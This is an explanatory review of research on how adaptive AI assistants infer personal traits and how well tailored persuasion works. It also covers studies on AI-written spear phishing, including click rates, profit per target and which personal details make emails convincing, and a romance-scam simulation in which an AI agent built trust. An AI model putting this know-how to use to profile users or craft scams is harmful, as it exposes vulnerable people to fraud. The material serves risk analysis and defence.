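A more recent test suggests that a model can learn a good deal from a single conversation. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine attributes from each of 240 artificial conversations. Its first guess was right for 80% of demographic attributes and 75% of mental-health attributes. With three guesses, it identified 95% of the mental-health attributes. Details like age and marital status tended to be stated outright, so the model often didn't have to infer them. People in artificial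 conversations may also be more forthcoming than real people.

Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes earlier work that predicted personality from more than 3 million job-interview transcripts, with an average correlation of 0.37. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the differences between people. For some traits, models do no better than chance. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), the correlations for whether someone was outgoing were −0.02 for DeepSeek and −0.04 for GPT-4.1.

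How well a system can infer someone's personality depends partly on the subject of the conversation. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* trained small classifiers on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to sort people into three levels of each personality trait. For extraversion, accuracy was 44% above the baseline in conversations about relationships or self-reflection. If the baseline was a one-in-three chance, the classifier was right about 48% of the time.

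Models can do much better with the right material. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* reports that models given two-hour interviews with 1,052 people reproduced those people's responses with 85% accuracy. Unlike everyday chats, a researcher's interview covers a person's life systematically, but someone who confides in an assistant for a year may give it far more than two hours of material.

### Right on average, wrong about one person

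A system can be accurate across a population and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a betting company uses an assistant to detect gambling problems among 1,000 users, 50 of whom (5%) have one. The assistant flags 80% of the people with a problem (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those without one (its specificity).

The detector flags 40 of the 50 people who have a gambling problem. It also flags 10% of the other 950, which is 95 people. The chance that a flagged person really has the problem is therefore

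40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

The detector classifies 895 of the 1,000 users correctly, so the company could truthfully advertise an accuracy of nearly 90%, even though a detector that flagged nobody would classify 950 correctly.

In principle, an assistant that the same person uses every week can become more accurate as it collects more evidence. If a second detector were equally good and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 77% of the people flagged by both would have the problem. But mistakes about the same person are often not independent. Zaman and Garimella found that Llama 3.3 associated technical questions with men and contemporary interests with youth. Even with users' whole histories, it identified only half of the women as women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group. Each time a woman who writes software asks such a model for help with her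 code, it becomes more likely to classify her as a man.

How much these errors matter depends on what someone does with the guess. A flag that is right 30% of the time is a poor reason to close someone's account, but it is very useful to a fraudster choosing whom to send a betting scam, because flagged people are six times as likely to have the problem as people picked at random. The 95 people flagged by mistake would also get the scam, but those extra messages would cost the fraudster almost nothing.

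### Whether attackers already have this information

An adaptive system generally gives an attacker little help in finding basic facts about a person. Data brokers sell personal details, people post about their lives, and a search engine can often find someone's employer and home town.

The closest available evidence also gives it some support. Zaman and Garimella obtained the Google, YouTube and ChatGPT histories of 212 of their Indian participants and had Llama 3.3 guess the same attributes from each history. The table gives the F1 scores.

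| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

ChatGPT histories were about as revealing as the other two, though they revealed some attributes better than others. However, this mainly shows that Google could already profile its users about as well as OpenAI could. A fraudster can't normally buy a named person's search history. The study also compared only broad categories, such as age and income, which aren't enough for a scam that plays on someone's guilt about his mother.

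One reply to the objection is that adaptation makes the information easier to get. An assistant's memory already summarises what seemed important about a person, so nobody has to search for the details or buy them piece by piece. But a cheap model can summarise a stranger's public posts just as easily, and then the attacker doesn't need the assistant's memory.

A better reply is that the assistant's information is more recent. A broker's file may have the borrower's address from two years ago, while his assistant has a record of his mother going into hospital on Tuesday. Models can also update their estimates about a user quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tracked a model's internal estimate of the user's age group when a different person took over a conversation. Without any announcement of the change, the estimate usually matched the new person within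 one or two turns. Stored notes can still go out of date, as the persistent cough shows, but an assistant in regular use has many chances to correct them.

The strongest reply is that people say some things only in conversation. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026) reports a UK poll by the Social Market Foundation in which more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than friends or family. People who feel this way may tell an assistant things that they have told nobody else. Abhisek Dash, quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026), said that a single system now acts as a person's adviser, friend, doctor and lawyer, so it has information that people used to divide among several people.

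The strength of these replies depends on access to the memory. A lender that runs its own assistant has access from the start, so the objection hardly applies to it. An outsider would first need a data leak, a hacked account or a device that the user shares with someone else. Without one of these, a fraudster might find out the borrower's address and even the name of the nursing home, but probably not that his brother has offered to pay half.

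## Whether knowing the person makes persuasion more effective

The borrower's assistant has information about his debts and his guilt. This information helps a lender persuade him only if the message that works best on him differs from the one that works best on most customers. Otherwise, the lender can use the same message on him as on everyone else, without knowing anything about him.

### A simple model of tailoring

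The gain from tailoring, which is one form of adaptation uplift, is the average effect of the best message for each kind of person, minus the average effect of the best single message for everybody:

gain = Σ p(g) × maxₘ e(g, m) − maxₘ Σ p(g) × e(g, m)

Here p(g) is the share of people in group g, and e(g, m) is how far message m moves that group. The first term allows a different message for each group, while the second uses the same message for all of them.

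Tailoring the message to each group gains nothing when the same message is best for all of them, even if some groups are much easier to persuade. Suppose a lender's appeal to guilt moves anxious customers 8 points and relaxed ones 3, while an appeal to low monthly payments moves them 5 and 2. Guilt works better on both groups, so the lender would use it on everybody. Knowing who is anxious would still help the lender decide whom to contact.

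Tailoring helps when the groups need different messages. Suppose that half the customers respond to guilt and half to low payments, and that each message moves the group it suits 6 points and the other group 2. Sending either message to everybody moves people 4 points on average. If the lender identifies a customer's group correctly with probability q, tailoring moves people

6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q

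If the effects are 4.5 and 3.5 points instead of 6 and 2, a single message still moves people 4 points, but tailoring moves them only 3.5 + q points.

| Accuracy, q | Effect of tailoring when messages move people 6 or 2 points | Effect of tailoring when messages move people 4.5 or 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 6 | 4.5 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, the lender is guessing and gains nothing. When the two messages have similar effects, even perfect knowledge of the customer adds only half a point, and a small experiment would probably fail to detect that gain.

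A conversation can raise q. Suppose a customer's first remark points to the right group 60% of the time. Tailoring to that remark alone moves people 2 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.4 points. If the assistant waits for three such remarks and picks the group that most of them point to, it is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and the effect rises to 4.59 points. The first remark adds 0.4 points, and the next two together add about 0.19. This calculation assumes independent mistakes, as in the example of the two gambling detectors, so later remarks may add less in practice.

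The example also assumes that the lender knows which message works on which group. Ben Tappin and colleagues measured this for political advertising in a 2023 study of microtargeting, the use of data about people to tailor messages to individuals or small groups. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the study first divided more than 23,000 people between those who watched one of many video ads for a policy, either a US citizenship bill or a universal basic income, and those who read only basic information about it. Their answers were used to train a machine-learning model to predict which ads would work on which kinds of people. The researchers then showed over 5,000 people the best single ad, a random ad, or an ad that the model had picked using one to four of the viewer's characteristics.

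Picking an ad by a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more effective than showing everybody the best ad. Using more characteristics brought no further benefit. A 70% gain is large, since perfect accuracy gives only 50% in the first example above. To reach 70% with the same average of 4, the messages would have to move people 6.8 and 1.2 points. But the benefit varied considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

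### What the tailored message competes with

Experiments with language models often do not compare tailored messages with the best single message to send to everyone, which can make tailoring look more effective than it is.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. Most compared a message written for one kind of personality or moral outlook with a message written for another. In one, 120 people chose between iPhone ads that GPT-3 had written for extraverts and for introverts, and the more extraverted people leaned towards the extraverts' ad. This shows that a language model can write for a personality type, but comparing matched with mismatched messages exaggerates the benefit of tailoring. For example, if a matched message scores 6 points, a mismatched one 2, and a single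 message for everybody 4, the matched message beats the mismatched one by 4 points but the single message by only 2.

One of the experiments compared tailored ads with generic ones. Its 297 participants had already filled in a personality questionnaire for an earlier experiment. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both tailored to the trait on which that person was furthest from average. In people's first ratings, those who saw the tailored Rome ad were willing to pay $117 more for the trip, on a scale up to $2,000, than those who saw a generic ad. When the same people rated both ads, the gain was $58. For the sneakers, the gains were about $5 and $2, neither clearly different from zero.

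Participants did not have to pay these amounts. The generic ad was also a fairly weak comparison, because each participant saw one picked at random from five that ChatGPT wrote from a one-line prompt. A lender would test its generic messages and send the best.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people in the United States debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after. Some opponents received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. In a widely quoted result, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time.

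The 64.4% figure compares GPT-4 given facts about its opponent with humans not given them. It leaves out ties, so 50% would mean no difference, and it is not the share of people who changed their minds. It comes from an estimate that debating the informed GPT-4 raised the odds of agreeing more with one's opponent by 81.2%. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%.

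The figure therefore combines the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person with the effect of the six facts. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% compared with human opponents, which could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about half. By the same conversion, the informed GPT-4 would beat the uninformed one about 60% of the time. If the facts made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). With 150 debates of each kind, the evidence is suggestive but the estimate is imprecise.

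Human debaters given the same facts did no better than those without them, though they had only a few minutes to use them. GPT-4's style hardly changed when it had the facts. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used them to choose which issues to raise, as the lender in the model does when it chooses between guilt and low payments.

### Where a general message did as well

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether tailored political messages are more persuasive. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues while participants waited. Some participants read a message tailored to up to nine of their own attributes, some read one tailored to attributes they did not have, and others read one meant to persuade people in general.

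The general message moved opinions by 6.20 percentage points on average, the correctly tailored one by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12. The 1.37-point difference between the general and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance (p = 0.226). The range implied by that p-value runs from tailoring being about 3.6 points worse to its being about 0.9 points better. A small gain from tailoring is therefore possible, but a gain as large as the 2 points that perfect accuracy adds in the first example is unlikely. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

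On support for NATO, the correctly tailored message moved people 5.62 points and the wrongly tailored one 0.96, so it mattered a great deal whether GPT-4 had the right attributes. Yet the general message moved people 8.37 points. The lender model can produce the same pattern if the lender has a third message, perhaps a clear explanation of what the loan costs, that moves both groups 5 points. Tailoring then has to beat 5 points instead of 4. Since it moves people 2 + 4q points, it helps only when the lender is right more than 75% of the time, and even perfect accuracy adds only 1 point.

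*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also compared a single generic message with tailored messages and with conversations. Most of the AI treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring nor conversation was demonstrably more persuasive than the generic message.

The largest of these experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), had 76,977 participants. It tested three ways of tailoring persuasion to people's demographic data or initial opinion: instructions in the prompt, fine-tuning, and a personalised reward model (a second model that scores possible replies). In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) describe the effect of tailoring as small compared with the effects of model size, training methods and rhetorical strategy.

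A small effect can still be worth having when tailoring costs almost nothing. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports small but consistent gains in persuasiveness from matching political ads to personality in four studies. A simulation based on these studies estimated that about 2,490 more people in every 100,000 would rate an ad as persuasive if it matched their personality than if it had a typical mismatch. People who rate an ad as persuasive may not change their vote, however. The advantage may also be hard to remove. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies and found that tailored ads remained more persuasive.

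### What a wrong profile costs

An assistant often has to guess who it is dealing with, so its average persuasiveness depends partly on how much a wrong guess hurts persuasion. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured this with real donations. They preregistered their two experiments, publishing their plan before collecting the data. The 658 participants in the first experiment and 642 in the second each read six social-media posts for cancer charities and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus.

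Humans wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts addressed everybody, some addressed people who shared the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some addressed people with the opposite traits. In the last case, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

Tailoring affected donations differently in the two experiments. In the first, correctly tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a gain of about a quarter of a cent per post. Wrongly tailored posts received 11.0%, about the same as generic ones.

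Wrong tailoring had a clearer negative effect on people's ratings of the AI-written posts. On a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, the wrongly tailored posts in the second experiment scored 4.55, compared with 4.94 for generic posts and 4.93 for correctly tailored ones. The first experiment had a similar pattern. A wrong profile made no significant difference to the ratings of human-written posts in either experiment, perhaps because GPT-4.5 followed the profile more closely than people did.

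These profiles were wrong about nearly everything, whereas a real system is more likely to be partly wrong, for example about someone's age but not their politics. A system that detected when its guesses were uncertain could also use the general message instead and avoid most of the loss.

### Five days with an assistant that remembers

Most of these experiments lasted only minutes, but Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days about personal relationships, such as how to repair a strained one. The assistant received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and neither for a control group. Because the assistant had no hidden aim, the trial tested whether people are more willing to take advice from a system that knows them, but not whether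 such a system can manipulate them.

Knowing the person made little difference to the preregistered outcomes. Compared with the control group, people in the memory and profile groups did not feel closer to the assistant, report more intimate conversations, feel more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice, or feel more regret about what they had shared. In a final task that tested credulity, the assistant suggested unusual uses for a household object, and neither group accepted more of its impossible suggestions than the control group did. The only preregistered difference was that the profile group ended up more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group.

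Personalisation did seem to affect some exploratory outcomes, but the researchers had not preregistered these or corrected for the number of comparisons, so a few of the results could be due to chance. In the final task, the memory group accepted on average about half a suggestion more than the control group when the suggestions were plausible (p = 0.027). The number of personal details people disclosed rose from day to day in every group, but faster with memory (p = 0.011). If that result replicates, memory helps a system collect more information about a person even when it does not make the system more persuasive.

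After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the assistant's advice. The instructions to personalise answers may have put people off, rather than how much the assistant knew about them, because the memory group's assistant had those instructions but nothing to remember on the first day. The profile group's willingness then rose faster than the control group's and largely caught up.

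Time had a more consistent effect than personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the assistant each day and rated it as more competent and useful. A company that compared its long-standing users with new ones could easily mistake this growing familiarity for an effect of memory. The trial was large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, but it could have missed smaller ones.

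### Signals people did not mean to send

A headset or watch can give an assistant information that its user never chose to share. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argue aloud with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of each person's four conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size at every turn. The participants did not learn about this until halfway through.

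Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all conversations where the person started with a definite opinion, they moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

These effects are large, but the sample is small and the two versions of the chatbot differed in more than the signals. The version with the signals also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. In a preliminary test, which did not measure persuasion, judges rarely noticed emotional adaptation when the model had only the instructions, and nearly always noticed it when the model also had the signals. A cleaner experiment would keep the instructions and give the model somebody else's heart rate, just as Xie and colleagues gave WASP the wrong person's history.

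The chatbot also argued differently when it had the signals. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. It may have seemed more persuasive because it asked less and asserted more, which it could do without the signals. After Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. However, these conversations always came last, so disclosure may not have caused the drop.

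### Saying more instead of knowing more

Language models can persuade people without having any information about them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The standardised difference was 0.02, and researchers conventionally call even 0.2 small. The analysis cannot settle whether personalisation helps, because only one of its 12 estimates involved it. Its comparison of AI with people is also out of date, because the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

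More recent models beat even expert persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite debaters in 18,978 conversations. AI moved people's opinions on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the questions and researched them in advance.

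The researchers traced this advantage to the amount of information the AI provided. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had since received coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

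The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it does not prove that the claims themselves made the AI persuasive. The AI beat the experts without a profile of the person, but it still had some information about that person because it read each reply and could respond to it.

One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues consider is that a persuader who makes more arguments is more likely to make one that suits the listener. Making more arguments would then have much the same effect as tailoring them. In the model, the lender could send every customer both the guilt message and the low-payments message. If the unsuitable message did not weaken the suitable one, everybody would move 6 points, and the lender would get the full benefit of tailoring without profiling anyone.

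This works only when there is room for both. In a text message or a spoken sentence, the persuader has to choose, so knowing the person should help more. It may be relevant that Salvi and colleagues, who did find a gain, told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. But none of these studies varied both message length and how much the persuader knew about the person in the same experiment.

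### Why the results conflict

| Study | What the system knew | Format | Competing message | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues, as reported by MIT News | One to four characteristics, plus how similar people had responded | Video ad on a US policy | The best of many tested ads | Up to 70%, varying by policy |
| Matz and colleagues | One personality trait | Short product ad | A random generic ad | Clear for a trip, not for sneakers |
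| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Debate on a social or political issue | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds up by about half |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine attributes | 200-word political message | GPT-4's general message | None detected |
| *The levers of political persuasion* | Demographic data or initial opinion | Political conversation | AI without tailoring | Small |
| Caffier and colleagues | Four demographic facts | Short charity appeal | A generic appeal | Donations up in one of two experiments |

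Weak profiles do not explain the pattern well. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 similar information to what Salvi and colleagues had used, and often more, but found no gain. Using more characteristics did not help in Tappin and colleagues' study either. When Matz and colleagues tried giving ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent ad, so they went back to a single trait. Newer models might well do better, since the first four studies in the table used models from 2024 or earlier, or no language model at all.

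The profiles were still weak because they described kinds of people, without the details of a particular situation that the borrower's notes contain. A persuader given only his age, politics and personality would have no reason to leave out his brother's offer or argue against it.

The difference between single messages and conversations does not explain the pattern either. Matz and colleagues found a gain from a single tailored ad, while *The levers of political persuasion* found little gain from tailoring in conversation. Conversation may hide some of the benefit of adaptation, because the untailored system also learns about the person as they talk. The experiment would then measure only the advantage of starting with a profile, which shrinks with every reply.

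Both Tappin and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues found gains from personalisation on political questions, though people often hold political opinions firmly and have heard the arguments before, which might make them harder to persuade. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, the personalised GPT-4's lead over human opponents was no longer statistically clear on the topics where opinions were strongest. Outside politics, Matz and colleagues found a gain for a trip but not for sneakers. The model suggests that whether a topic is political matters less than whether people have different reasons for changing their minds about it. A weekend in Rome can appeal to one person for the nightlife and to another for the ruins, but there are fewer reasons to give for buying a pair of sneakers.

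The strength of the generic message used for comparison better explains the mixed results. Tailoring did well against a random one-line ad and against GPT-4 when it was limited to a sentence or two, but badly against a full message that GPT-4 had written to persuade people in general. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support. Its AI-written ads only tied with human ones when both targeted a personality trait, but won 59.1% of comparisons when they used general principles such as authority and consensus. These were separate experiments, and neither compared tailored ads with generic ones.

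Tappin and colleagues' study is the exception, since its tailored ads beat the best of many tested ads. Their system used data on how thousands of similar people had responded to each ad, which the language models lacked. GPT-4 had to infer what, say, a young conservative woman finds convincing, and Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that such inferences are often inaccurate or stereotyped. So knowing who somebody is may not help much without evidence of what persuades people like them.

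This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, the most valuable thing an assistant could learn about the borrower is how he reacts to different appeals. A lender's assistant is well placed to learn this because it can track whether he applies for the loan. According to MIT News, Tappin's co-author David Rand similarly said that Facebook can keep improving its ad targeting because it can see whether people bought a product, while political campaigns rarely get such clear feedback.

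### What these experiments did not test

None of these studies updated a model's weights for each person over several weeks. *The levers of political persuasion* used fine-tuning to tailor arguments to demographic data or initial opinions, but didn't give each participant a separate adapter that kept learning from their conversations. The DeepMind trial lasted five days and gave the model its memories as text.

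An adapter might capture habits that nobody would think to write in a note, such as a borrower's tendency to agree when a question already assumes the answer. But no experiment described here shows whether training an adapter to predict what he writes or chooses would also make it better at changing his mind.

The experiments also did not test the kind of decision the borrower faces. Participants risked a ten-cent bonus, named a price they would not have to pay, or rated their agreement with a policy. They usually talked to a system they had no history with, about a subject the researchers had chosen. None of these studies compared an assistant that had a concealed commercial aim and a person's private confidences with the same assistant without the confidences.

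Repetition may matter most. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. An assistant with a memory can return to the subject every week and use its record of which arguments the person has already rejected. The effects might build up, or the person might get tired of the subject.

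## Phishing, scams and other social engineering

Average effects on opinion are a poor guide to fraud. A political campaign gains by moving many people a little, but a fraudster can fail with 999 people out of 1,000 and still make money from the last one, because the failures cost almost nothing. A message that puts off most readers but completely convinces a few could be a very profitable scam, even though it would look useless in a persuasion experiment.

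Fraud also depends more on trust than on argument. The man with the loan already wants to pay for his mother's care, so a fraudster posing as the nursing home's accounts office only has to convince him that the email comes from the home. If the email includes his mother's name and the date she moved in, he may take them as proof that the sender is genuine. Personal details might therefore help a scam even where they add little to a political message.

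Contact can also last much longer. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster poses as a friend or partner for weeks or months before suggesting a fake investment.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, model the economics of phishing. In simplified form,

expected profit per target = p × q × m − c

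Here p is the chance that the target responds, for example by clicking a link, q is the chance that a response leads to a payment, m is the size of the payment, and c is the cost of researching and contacting the target.

Adaptation could affect every term. Automated research lowers c. Credible details raise p, as does good timing, such as writing in the week the man's mother goes into hospital. Remembering earlier conversations might raise q and m by building trust. If c falls far enough, the fraudster can also target people who were not worth the trouble before.

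### Emails written for one person

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. Heiding and colleagues tested it on 101 people recruited around universities, who had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails. An ordinary phishing email got 12% to click its link. An AI tool that searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email got 54% to click. Emails written by human experts also got 54%, and the AI tool with a person checking its work got 56%.

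However, the experts had sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects. They only needed to know that the recipients were students and researchers. As in the political experiments, a strong general message did as well as individually tailored ones. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. Heiding and colleagues also expect a shared email to work less well on a more varied audience.

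The experiment gives clearer evidence about the time and money phishing takes. Researching a target and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the tool did both for about four cents. The tool, which used models from 2024, produced accurate and useful profiles in 88% of cases.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Small open models summarised web search results for each employee's email address and used the summary to write a personalised email. The researchers report that 10.0% of recipients clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person.

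The groups that received tailored and generic emails differed, because tailored emails could go only to staff with public information online, while most generic ones went to staff without any. However, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 got a click (5.9%), compared with 330 of 3,177 tailored emails (10.4%). On this fairer comparison, tailoring raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8. The paper gives 2.74, and BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by one of the institutes involved, gives 2.4.

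Even 1.8 may overstate what the personal details contributed, because some of the gain may have come from more attractive topics. The tailored emails mostly concerned conferences, collaborations and seminars, whereas one generic email was a password notice modelled on those in earlier training and the other was a survey invitation. Comparing the tailored emails with a general invitation like the one Heiding's experts wrote would have been a harder test.

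Tailored emails did not get more clicks when the models had more information about the recipient. Their click rate was 12.7% among people with short profiles, 12.1% among those with medium profiles and 6.3% among those with long ones. Generic emails had a click rate of about 5.5% among people with long profiles, so tailoring added less than one percentage point for that group. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and strayed from the details, which made the emails vaguer.

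The information was good enough for a much better email than the models wrote. A senior researcher with the same material, five minutes to read it and two minutes to write, got 24.2% of 99 recipients to click. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial, so stronger models would probably come closer to the researcher's result.

The researchers trained an adapter only to help a model write well-formed emails. They used the same adapter for every recipient and put each recipient's personal information in the prompt, so the adaptation to each person lasted for one answer.

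Combining these click rates with Heiding and colleagues' assumptions gives a rough idea of what tailoring is worth. They assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that payments average $136. The table prices manual work at $5.47 an hour, their figure for the average Russian wage, and leaves out the small cost of sending an email.

| Email | Click rate | Expected income | Cost of tailoring | Expected profit |
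|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.85% | 18.7 cents | None | 18.7 cents |
| Tailored by AI | 10.39% | 33.2 cents | 3.0 cents | 30.2 cents |
| Tailored by hand | 24.24% | 77.5 cents | 63.8 cents | 13.7 cents |

The AI-tailored email earns the most, even though the handmade one gets more than twice as many clicks. Czybik and colleagues' system produced about 80 emails an hour on one graphics processor, which would earn about $24. A person can write only eight or nine an hour, which would earn about $1.20 on top of their wage. For wealthy targets, the handmade email earns more per target once a successful scam brings in more than about $190, although writing speed still limits how many targets one person can reach.

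The 2.35% conversion rate comes from legitimate online marketing, because Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for fraud. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. At their lowest estimated rate, 0.6%, AI tailoring brings in an extra 3.7 cents per email and costs 3 cents, so it is barely profitable.

### Which details help and which arouse suspicion

In *Engineered Persuasion*, a Brigham Young University study, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of personal detail in phishing emails. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write each of them eight emails. The lowest level of detail used only the person's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker's first name and a project they shared. Participants knew the emails were simulated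 phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100, and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

Across 1,436 ratings, convincingness rose by 2.40 points per level, and the odds of intending to click rose by 28%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of clicking at the lowest level, which means odds of 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. Going up three levels multiplies the odds by 1.28³, or about 2.10:

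0.111 × 2.10 ≈ 0.233

Converting back gives 0.233 / 1.233, or about 19%. Three extra levels of detail would nearly double this person's chance of clicking.

That calculation applies to an individual. In the survey as a whole, the share who said they would click rose less steeply, from 31.9% to 43.0%, because people varied widely in how willing they were to click in the first place. The evidence for an increase over the lowest level was much stronger for the highest level than for the second and third, neither of which clearly raised the intention to click.

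The highest level included the sort of information hardest for a stranger to find. Staff pages often list job titles but usually not shared projects. An assistant with access to someone's email or a long memory of their work could easily have both the project and the coworker's name. When an email came from a named person who mentioned the coworker, 47.3% of recipients said they would click, compared with 31.0% when it came from a department. But all the emails that mentioned a coworker were at the highest level, so the study can't separate the effect of the coworker's name from that of the other details.

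Some details made people suspicious, usually because they were wrong or did not fit how the person worked. One participant was asked about lesson plans but did not write any. Others noticed vague references to a conference, or a tone too formal for their office. Of 329 comments about personal relevance, 109 gave it as a reason for doubt. The use of email raised suspicion more consistently, with 58 of 62 comments about the means of communication being negative, for example because a colleague would have shared the document on Microsoft Teams. A fraudster working from a web search has to guess at such details, but one with an organisation's real messages could avoid many of these mistakes.

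Participants who did not intend to click were also less likely to report the more personal emails. Reports fell from 37% of their choices at the lowest level of personalisation to 28% at the highest, while deletions rose from 14% to 20%. This could help a fraudster targeting a whole company, because deleting an email protects only the person who received it.

The survey is weak evidence of how many people would click in real life. In more than a third of responses, participants said they would open a link in an email they had been told was fake, several times the rate in Czybik and colleagues' field test. Participants had no real link to click, no genuine emails for comparison and no option to ignore a message. They had also supplied the personal details themselves, so the model started with accurate information. The differences between levels are more useful than the absolute figures, but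 they too might change for a busy person who is not looking for a scam.

### A week with an artificial friend

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the friendly conversations that lead up to a fake investment. Greenberg covered it for WIRED in July 2026, in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*. The researchers told 22 people that they were in a study of how relationships form online. Each person texted two strangers for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day each. One stranger was a human and the other an AI agent. Both followed plans based on scammers' training material but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

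Participants gave the AI an average trust score of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the human (p = 0.007). Ten people (46%) installed the AI's app, and four (18%) installed the human's. The AI's lead was clearest for emotional trust. The difference in perceived reliability could more easily have been chance (p = 0.076).

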